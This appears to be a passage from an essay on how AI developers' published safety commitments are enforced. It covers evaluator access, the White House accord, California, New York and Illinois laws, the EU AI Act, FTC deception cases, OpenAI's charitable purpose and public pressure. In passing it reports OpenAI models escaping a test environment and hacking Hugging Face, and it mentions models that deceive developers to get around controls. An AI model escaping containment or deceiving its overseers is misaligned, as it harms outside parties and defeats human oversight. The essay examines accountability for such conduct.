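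Infobae and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* report the METR terms. METR may also state publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified. These terms apply only to METR, which is so far alone in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator. In the lowest tier, organisations such as the biosecurity group SecureBio do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic does not test the September pledge either. McCandlish says the study began well before the pledge and is separate from it, and METR did that work under a broader right of redaction that covered any non-public information.

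Altman had spoken of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asks readers to imagine an employee who may discuss company information only with approved colleagues. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

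"Employee-like access" is vague, but, as Lindley reasoned about the smoke ball, vagueness doesn't help a promisor who falls short on every reasonable reading. The phrase could reasonably mean the access of a typical engineer, or perhaps only that of someone on the company's own risk team, and Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to the latter. It is hard to think of an employee in a position like that of Apollo's team. Projects that end after four months, or after six weeks in the case of Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, also look more like visits than employment. OpenAI's best defence is that this is only a first phase, in which case it has neither kept nor broken the pledge yet.

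Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as honouring the White House accord of 29 September, without mentioning Altman's pledge of the 12th. He suspects that the company is retreating to the weaker commitment.

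On Thomson's view, a company's reason for acting doesn't affect whether it infringes anyone's claim. In one of her examples, a man promises to be outside a drugstore at seven and forgets, but happens to be there at seven after going out for cigarettes. He has behaved badly, but he hasn't infringed the claim of the person he promised. So if OpenAI gave assessors employee-like access because of the accord, it would have done what Altman said. But keeping a smaller pledge wouldn't satisfy the earlier one. If Ana promised Ben her van and later promised all her neighbours help with their boxes, she would still owe Ben the van after helping them.

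The arrangements that followed the September pledges contain clearer promises. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with its assessors. Each agreement was made to a named assessor that accepted it, and OpenAI presumably can't cancel its duties under it just by changing its mind. If OpenAI locked Apollo's team out of the building in the second month, Apollo could complain that OpenAI had broken its word to Apollo in particular.

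Members of the public would then be like the parents waiting for the taxi. The agreement is largely for their benefit, but they didn't make it and can't stop the parties from changing it. An evaluator that wanted more work from a company might be tempted not to insist on its rights. It therefore matters that Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), reserves a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it, but if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. The public would then at least learn that something was missing.

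### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, although *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reported that nobody can legally enforce it. A commitment can be morally binding without being legally enforceable, just as Gold's weak rights support a demand or a rebuke but not force. The remaining question is who has such a right under the accord.

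The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. Each company commits to monitor its models with robust internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, engage an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

Some of this is definite, such as whether a company has an outside auditor or the board committee, but people could argue for a long time over whether its controls are "robust". As Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes, the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, so a company could comply by hiring a lenient auditor to run easy tests.

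The companies also say that the controls should ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Thomson discusses a father who tells the dentist that his son Charlie will be there at four. Strictly speaking, she thinks, he hasn't promised anything, because he has given his word about what someone else will do. But the dentist still has a claim against him if Charlie doesn't come. If a company likewise gives its customers its word that its models will not break into other people's systems, it may owe those customers a warning, and perhaps compensation, when one does, however hard it tried to prevent this. But the companies' wording can also be read as a commitment only to the controls, whose purpose is to prevent hacking.

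Trump may be the promisee, since he signed the document, but he signed it alongside the companies, so it isn't clear whether he was accepting their commitments or joining in a shared statement. An earlier pledge, that new data centres would not raise household electricity prices, was clearer about whom the companies answered to. In The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), a speaker tells the President that the companies signing it are "making themselves accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people". A householder would know that this pledge concerned her, and if she suspected a breach, she could at least start by checking her electricity bill.

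The accord's title suggests a different answer. It is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. If the commitment is joint in Gilbert's sense, the signatories owe the controls to one another, and Meta could demand that OpenAI appoint an auditor. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which they can only do together. However, the text commits "each of our companies" to the controls whether or not the law requires them. That sounds more like six separate commitments in one document, since no company made its own conditional on what the others did.

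On the joint reading, the signatories could release one another if competition became too fierce, because Gilbert allows the parties to a joint commitment to cancel it together. The public would have no more say than Cara has over the van. Yet the document describes developing the technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote the next day that it should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. These statements come close to what Thomson calls an invitation to rely. Most people who heard them probably did nothing in response, like the readers of her advertisement. But a hospital might have bought a model because the developer assured it that an outside auditor had checked the controls. That hospital would have accepted the invitation and acted on it, and the signatories couldn't cancel its claim by agreeing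 among themselves.

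## How regulators and courts can enforce a published commitment

A hospital that buys a model because of the developer's assurances has its own claim against the developer. Most people have neither bought anything from a developer nor accepted a promise from one, so if a developer ignores its safety policy, they depend on public authorities to act. Those authorities have several options, only some of which have much to do with promising. A legislature can make it a legal duty to follow the policy, as in California, New York and Illinois, or impose safety duties directly, as the European Union does. Officials can also treat a broken policy as a deception. In OpenAI's case, they can rely on the charitable purpose for which its founders set it up.

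### California's duty to follow one's own framework

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer counts as large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

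The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or specify the safeguards, so a developer may write a strict or lax framework, as long as the framework covers the ten subjects and the developer follows it.

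A developer that breaks its published commitment faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general may sue for the penalty. The same maximum applies to a developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance.

Suppose the village council passed a by-law requiring anyone who lends out a van to post their terms on the noticeboard and keep to them. If Ana turned Ben away in breach of her card, the council could fine her even if he had never read it. Her duty would come from the by-law, so it wouldn't matter whom she was addressing or whether anyone had accepted. SB 53 works in the same way, in that the developer supplies the content of the duty, but the statute creates the duty itself, whether or not the developer has promised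 anybody anything.

The developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A law of this kind wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, and at most would have made the company give its reasons.

A developer could apparently change its rules and wait 30 days to tell the public. During that time, it would be refusing people what its published rules still promised them. The attorney general could argue that the published version binds the developer until a new one replaces it, but SB 53 doesn't settle this.

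The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, defined as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A pledge about children's safety or household electricity bills would normally fall outside the framework, however firmly the company made it.

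### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the first of its models to reach that level. The framework calls for special safeguards against high-risk models that might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what they can do. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

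OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that the model hadn't shown this ability in tests. The company accepted that its framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It said it had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the documents ambiguous.

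If this were a contract, the ambiguity might hurt OpenAI, since courts often read unclear terms against whoever wrote them. But courts are usually reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule, so OpenAI might do better against the attorney general than against a customer. SB 53 excuses a misleading *statement* that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so OpenAI would still have broken its own rules even if it sincerely misread them.

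The clarification is awkward for OpenAI too, because it appeared just when the company needed it, like a condition that Ana adds on Friday. Yet OpenAI could lawfully have amended the framework before the release and published its reasons. The dispute may therefore depend on whether OpenAI changed its rules before the release.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of developers. That is fair, but requiring little also makes a breach easier to prove. The attorney general need only show that OpenAI didn't do what it had written, not that the model was dangerous. Nolan reports a public accusation, not a lawsuit, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

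### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of California's SB 53 word for word, including the requirements that developers comply with their own frameworks and publish changes to them within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

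New York also sets up a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must pay its running costs and file a statement with it naming their main owners and contacts. A developer that doesn't file may have to pay $1,000 a day. The office can write further rules about what developers report, so New York may gradually learn more than California does about whether developers follow their frameworks.

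New York and California both adopted lower penalties than their legislators first proposed. An amendment cut New York's maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An analysis for the California Legislature shows a similar cut in SB 53, from $10 million to $1 million, and the addition of the good-faith exception.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must publish and follow a framework from January 2028 and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they have. The penalties match New York's, and skipping the audit is itself a violation.

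The auditor has a right to see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. These requirements are much more specific than the White House accord's reference to an external auditor.

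But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient. The attorney general receives only a redacted copy under these rules, although a subpoena might produce the rest. The auditor also checks the developer against the developer's own framework, so a lax framework makes the audit easier to pass.

None of the three states gives the public a way to enforce the framework directly. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right of action. California's SB 53 has no such provision, but only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and according to a summary in the National Law Review, private plaintiffs can't sue for noncompliance.

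California's unfair competition law may offer a narrow way round this. It lets people who have lost money or property through an unlawful business practice sue over it, sometimes even when the statute that the practice violated gives them no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's supreme court let customers sue this way over violations of a federal banking law that they couldn't enforce directly. Someone who paid for a model because of a framework that the developer was ignoring might try the same argument. A neighbour whose only complaint is being less safe couldn't, because the law requires a loss of money or property.

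Locke held that anyone may punish a wrong but only the injured party may seek reparation. These statutes leave punishment to the attorney general and provide no reparation, though all three preserve whatever remedies people have under other laws. In Illinois, the penalties go into a fund belonging to the attorney general's office.

The federal government could also interfere with enforcement. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, but Congress could override all three, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

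### Fines in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act puts duties directly on the providers of general-purpose models, regardless of what they have chosen to publish. Providers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

A provider can use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that it is meeting these duties. Under the code's safety chapter, a provider that signs commits to write a safety and security framework, carry it out, and give a copy to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

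The Commission can therefore fine a provider only if it finds that the provider infringed the Act intentionally or negligently, or obstructed its enquiries. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, but a company that signed it and ignored its own framework would lose its easiest defence. Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission may take commitments under the code into account when setting the amount. Its power to fine began in August 2026. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

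Article 93 comes much closer to enforcing a promise. If the Commission has serious concerns about a model, it may open a dialogue with the provider, who can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding. By that point, the provider has made them to a particular body that has accepted them, and it can no longer cancel them by editing a web page.

The Commission is responsible for enforcing these duties. A company that builds a product on another company's model can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the rules, but it can't make the office fine anyone. The Act itself gives members of the public no right to compensation from the provider.

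### When a broken policy is a deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was enforcing companies' published policies long before AI frameworks existed. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. In the 1990s, no general federal law required websites to protect their visitors' privacy, but many posted privacy policies. The FTC took the view that a company deceives its customers if it posts a policy and then doesn't follow it.

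The FTC brought its first internet privacy case in 1998 against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages. It said GeoCities had misled members about what it did with their information. In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, a failing online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' details and then put them up for sale. Both companies were free not to publish a privacy policy, but once they published one, they had to avoid misleading people with it.

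The FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It would clearly have a strong case against an AI developer that advertised outside testing and skipped it. A case based on a framework that only specialists read is harder, because someone choosing a chatbot to check his spelling has probably never opened it. The hospital from the earlier example could give much better evidence that the framework mattered to a customer.

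Deception also differs from breaking a promise. Ana broke her promise to Ben without deceiving him, because she meant what she said on Monday and told him on Friday that she had changed her mind. Similarly, the FTC can pursue a developer that secretly ignores the policy on its website, but will find it harder to object to one that announces a new policy and follows it.

Announcing a change to a commitment isn't always enough to escape it. Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses for children, told customers that it wouldn't share their details. It later rewrote the policy and rented out information collected under the old one. The FTC objected to this retroactive use, and the company settled in 2004. Lord Justice Bowen had made a similar distinction in the smoke ball case between newcomers and people who had already done their part. With a safety policy, it is hard to find anyone who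 has given something in return for it.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It typically negotiates a consent order, in which the company agrees to behave in specified ways, often for 20 years. If the company breaks the order, it can face a civil penalty of a little over $50,000 per violation. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order in a case about misleading users with its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, which was a commitment to the FTC rather than to users. Users can't sue under Section 5 at either stage.

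Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026) that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation. An investigation lets the agency collect evidence, but it isn't a finding that any company has deceived anyone.

The states have similar laws, and two of them have already gone to court. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The suit contains ten claims, with civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida later asked for a temporary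 injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would go well beyond making the company correct its advertising.

California's lawsuit arose from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August, a group of state attorneys general complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had never confirmed that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September. He said that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to keep their models from carrying out cyberattacks (California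 Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

He sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His office also alleges a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or comfort, and a breach of the law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot". It told CBS News that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings.

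Bonta could have brought these claims even without SB 53. That law's duty to report a "critical safety incident" mostly applies after death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It also applies when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company's servers might not trigger this duty. SB 53 could still matter if OpenAI's framework required precautions that the company didn't take.

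Even if OpenAI had published nothing about safety, Bonta could still argue in the nuisance claim that it put the public in danger, because that claim doesn't depend on a promise or a misleading statement. The fraud claim depends on what the company led people to believe, so its public assurances may be useful evidence for the state.

### What a breach could cost a large developer

For a developer with $20 billion of annual turnover, the maximum penalties differ enormously:

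| Law | Who may seek the penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Illinois's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | $600 million |
| FTC Act | FTC | Usually nothing for a first deception, then a little over $50,000 per violation of an order |
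| Florida's deception law | Florida's attorney general | $10,000 per violation |

A company with about $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, roughly every 26 minutes. If keeping to its framework would delay a valuable model by a month, that penalty would hardly affect its decision whether to comply. A board would notice the European maximum, which equals about 11 days of revenue.

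The comparison depends on what counts as one violation. If a developer releases a model without a safeguard that its framework requires, a court might count one violation, or one for each day the model stays available. SB 53 doesn't define the unit. To reach the European figure at the maximum penalty, California would need to prove 600 violations, New York about 200, and Florida 60,000. A state can plausibly allege 60,000 violations if it treats each misleading message to a customer as a separate one.

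On Holmes's "bad man" view, a developer could treat a $1 million penalty as the price of ignoring its framework. Paying the penalty wouldn't give it permission to do so, any more than a fine would for the driver outside the fire station. But when the penalty is low, compliance depends heavily on the company's conscience and on what its customers and employees will tolerate. A lawsuit can also hurt the company by exposing internal documents and ending in a finding that it broke its own rules.

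### OpenAI's founding purpose

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. When people give money to a charity for a particular purpose, its directors must use the money for that purpose. This duty is unusual because the directors may not owe it to anyone in particular. No individual beneficiary can release OpenAI from its mission, and letting everyone sue over it would burden the courts. Charity law therefore makes the attorney general mainly responsible for enforcing the duty.

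When OpenAI proposed a more conventional corporate form for its business, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. In September 2025 they wrote to its board after several young people who had used ChatGPT died. MLex (2025) quotes their warning that safe deployment "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. They treated safety as part of the purpose for which OpenAI had been given its assets, regardless of its latest policy.

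The following month they let the plan go ahead on conditions. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta says he secured concessions to protect the charitable assets, prioritise safety and keep OpenAI in California. Under the terms Delaware announced, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety. The nonprofit's safety committee can also halt the release of a model that would otherwise be permissible.

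These concessions pass the tests for a promise better than any published safety framework does. OpenAI made them to two named officials, who had bargained for them and accepted them, and it can't release itself by changing its mind. "Prioritise safety" is vague, but the committee has a specific power to halt a release. The attorneys general can insist that the committee keep this power, but they can't easily make the committee use it. A later attorney general might also choose not to insist, and the public couldn't sue instead.

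Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024 to enforce its founding purpose. He claimed that Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, had taken his money on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In California, the people who can sue over a charity's assets include the attorney general, the charity's directors and anyone with a contractual interest in the assets. A donation alone isn't normally enough. Musk therefore needed to show that he had given his money on agreed terms, which would put him in Ben's position.

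In March 2025, early in Musk's case, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring. She thought it was a close question whether the emails and other evidence showed that Musk's donations came with an enforceable promise. A real promisee must also sue in time. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019, so Musk had to explain why he waited five years to sue.

Musk was an odd champion for the public, because he had since founded a competing AI company. The legal counterpart to a complaint of hypocrisy is the doctrine of unclean hands, which lets a judge refuse some remedies to a claimant who has behaved badly in the same matter. More importantly, if the promise had been made to Musk alone, he could have released OpenAI from it, perhaps in return for shares, and few people who care about OpenAI's mission would accept that. The attorney general could still have enforced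 the charitable purpose, since it was never Musk's to waive.

### Suing over harm

People who have suffered harm may be able to sue without relying on a promise. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private plaintiff sues OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and "negligent undertaking". Most of these claims concern how the company made and sold its product.

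The last is closer to promising. Someone who takes on the job of protecting others and does it carelessly may be liable to a person hurt as a result. Macdonald was in this position once Jones was relying on his rope. A published commitment to monitor models for dangerous behaviour, for instance, might help prove that the developer had taken on such a job. The plaintiff would still have to show that the developer's carelessness in doing it caused the injury. There is usually nothing to sue over until somebody gets hurt, even if the developer has been ignoring its framework for months.

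## What customers, investors, employees and the public may do

People who buy a developer's models, own its shares, work for it or read about it can respond without waiting for an injury or for a public official to act. They can respond in several ways, some of which need more justification than others.

Customers, investors, employees and members of the public can stop dealing with the company. A customer who cancels her subscription is exercising a liberty, as Ben does when he stops lending Ana his tools, and she doesn't have to show that the company broke its word. They can also criticise the company or demand that it keep its published commitment, but they need standing to do so. Or they can organise other people so that breaking the commitment hurts the company more than keeping it would. This comes close to enforcement, and the organisers have to justify the pressure itself.

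### Leaving

A company with millions of subscribers won't notice when one of them cancels, but a large buyer can bargain before it signs. A hospital can refuse to buy a model unless the developer commits in the contract to outside testing and to giving notice before it changes its safety framework. The hospital needs no standing to ask for this, because the developer is free to decline. Once both have signed, the hospital has a definite promise, though it could trade these terms for a discount without asking its patients.

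Buyers can also use their business to weaken a commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. If the Pentagon had only taken its business elsewhere, it would have exercised the same liberty as the hospital. But Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Anthropic also vowed to challenge in court any attempt to designate it a supply chain risk. A government that uses an official label to punish a supplier goes beyond a buyer's liberty to choose what to buy.

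An investor can sell her shares as freely as a customer can cancel a subscription, but the company loses no money directly because someone else buys them. An employee can resign, and may be much harder to replace than a customer.

Someone who joined Anthropic because of its pledge to pause could leave when the company dropped it, but to demand a pause as the promisee, she would have to prove that someone had promised her one. Holden Karnofsky defended the change from inside Anthropic in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He explained that the company had always been able to revise the policy, although people could easily get the impression that it was binding itself. In the comments, one reader wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another wrote that people had based career decisions on it. Karnofsky guessed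 that there was some truth in such claims, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had relied on it.

### Speaking from inside

An employee who stays can report what outsiders can't see, such as the company skipping a test it had promised to run. Nobody could accuse her of meddling in her own workplace, though she might be complicit if she signed off on the release. She also owes her employer confidentiality, which presumably gives way when silence would hide a serious danger, but not for every small departure from the company's framework.

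Whether an employee dares to speak out depends partly on her employer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked nine developers sixteen questions about whistleblowing. It judged Meta's written policy reasonable, but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. It also urged the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to adopt and publicise a whistleblower policy.

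Shareholders of a listed company can usually put a proposal to a vote, such as a request that the board report each year on whether the company followed its safety framework. Boards can generally disregard the result, so a proposal is closer to a formal demand than to enforcement.

Employees have also written open letters. During the Pentagon dispute, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed one urging limits on military uses of AI. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). OpenAI then made its own deal, in which the Pentagon agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's. The letter may have helped, but OpenAI also had Anthropic's example and would have looked bad if it had accepted less.

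A much larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir shows that 267 signed anonymously. By 2 August, Willison (2026) was quoting a total of 1,324.

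The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026)). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for slowing down if that ever became necessary. The signatories did not demand an immediate pause, or that any company keep an earlier pledge. They hardly needed standing to ask this, since anyone may ask a government for help. The letter also had support from management. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

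Within two months, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for a slower pace. The letter may not have been the reason, because OpenAI had revealed a week before it appeared that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training and was the first he had felt "viscerally".

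Before the letter, Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed the option of slowing down. The Future of Life Institute notes that their endorsement was conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. The letter showed how many employees wanted the tools such an agreement would need, but there is no good evidence that it changed either company's position.

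### Google's missing model card

Outsiders can only criticise what they can find out, so they often start with a missing document. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a short report on a model's tests and limits. When Fortune (2025) asked about it, a spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". A week later Google still hadn't published one, and Fortune reported an apparent breach of the company's promises to governments.

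Google published its first safety report almost a month after the release. On 28 April it added that "third party external testers" had taken part, without naming them, according to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*. PauseAI, an activist group, argues that the delay violated the spirit of the commitments Google made at the Seoul summit in 2024. It also thinks Google plainly violated another of these commitments by not saying whether governments had been involved in the testing, even when reporters asked.

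The British government had co-hosted the Seoul summit, so it was well placed to insist that signatories keep their agreements. In July a member of parliament asked what it thought of Google's compliance. The minister, Feryal Clark, didn't say whether Google had complied. She replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that its AI Security Institute was talking to the major developers (Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025)).

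On 29 August a cross-party group of parliamentarians wrote to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, counted 60 signatories, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) later listed 63. The promise was not made to the parliamentarians, but if the government had accepted it on the public's behalf, the public's elected representatives could reasonably complain that nobody was enforcing it.

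The letter can't have produced the model card, which Google had published four months earlier. Press exposure may have led Google to publish the card sooner, though Google had already said it was coming. The campaign's clearest result was getting Google to confirm, when Time magazine covered the letter, that it had not given the AI Security Institute access to the model before release. Reporters had been trying to find this out since the spring.

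### Boycotts

QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to stop using ChatGPT, began over issues largely unrelated to safety frameworks. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* lists political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the use of an OpenAI model to screen résumés for the US immigration service. At that stage the organisers claimed 17,000 pledges to cancel, which nobody outside the campaign could easily verify.

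The campaign grew quickly after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, and the organisers soon claimed a total of 1.5 million, though it isn't clear what they were counting. Common Dreams describes the 1.5 million as people who cancelled their subscriptions or stopped using ChatGPT, whereas Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, also includes those who only shared messages about the boycott. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) says only that the campaign mobilised over 1.5 million people.

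Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States that weekend. The boycott may have contributed, but Anthropic had also been front-page news for several days, and people who downloaded Claude may have kept using ChatGPT. The limits in OpenAI's contract can't have been a response to the surge in cancellations, because the Pentagon had agreed to them before OpenAI announced the deal.

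The boycott's organisers were trying to make OpenAI's conduct expensive, but they were mostly not enforcing a promise. OpenAI is one of several developers that once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans, and a boycott over that reversal would have come closer to enforcing one. Customers may still boycott a company over its president's donations, but since the company owes them no duty on that matter, they are bargaining with it rather than enforcing a promise.

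If a boycott is meant to enforce a published commitment, the organisers should name the breach and tell the company what would end the campaign. Otherwise the company cannot comply, and the boycott only punishes it.

### Suing as an investor

In the United States, investors can bring a securities class action if false statements led them to pay too much for their shares. This is a form of enforcement, because a court can make the company pay, but investors enforce only their own right to accurate information about what they bought. If a developer quietly ignored its framework and its share price never fell, they would have no loss to recover, even if the developer had put everyone else in great danger.

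Charles River Associates' *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) describes a growing number of securities suits over what companies have said about AI. Keystone counts about 16 in 2025, or 8% of all federal securities class actions that year. The plaintiffs usually complain that a company exaggerated what its AI could do or earn. In January 2026 investors sued the computing company CoreWeave over delays to its data centres (The D&O Diary, *AI Infrastructure Company Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit*, 2026). The D&O Diary also reported a June suit by investors against Microsoft over the sales and costs of its Copilot assistant, and neither suit was about a safety commitment.

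If an investor sued over a safety commitment, the company would probably argue that it was only an aspiration. Tesla used a similar defence successfully in *Lamontagne v. Tesla* for some of its statements about the timing, safety and capability of its self-driving technology. According to the Daily Journal, the court dismissed the investors' case because many of the statements were predictions, mere puffery or accompanied by adequate warnings. The same defence failed for the smoke ball company, but that company had deposited money in a bank to back its promise.

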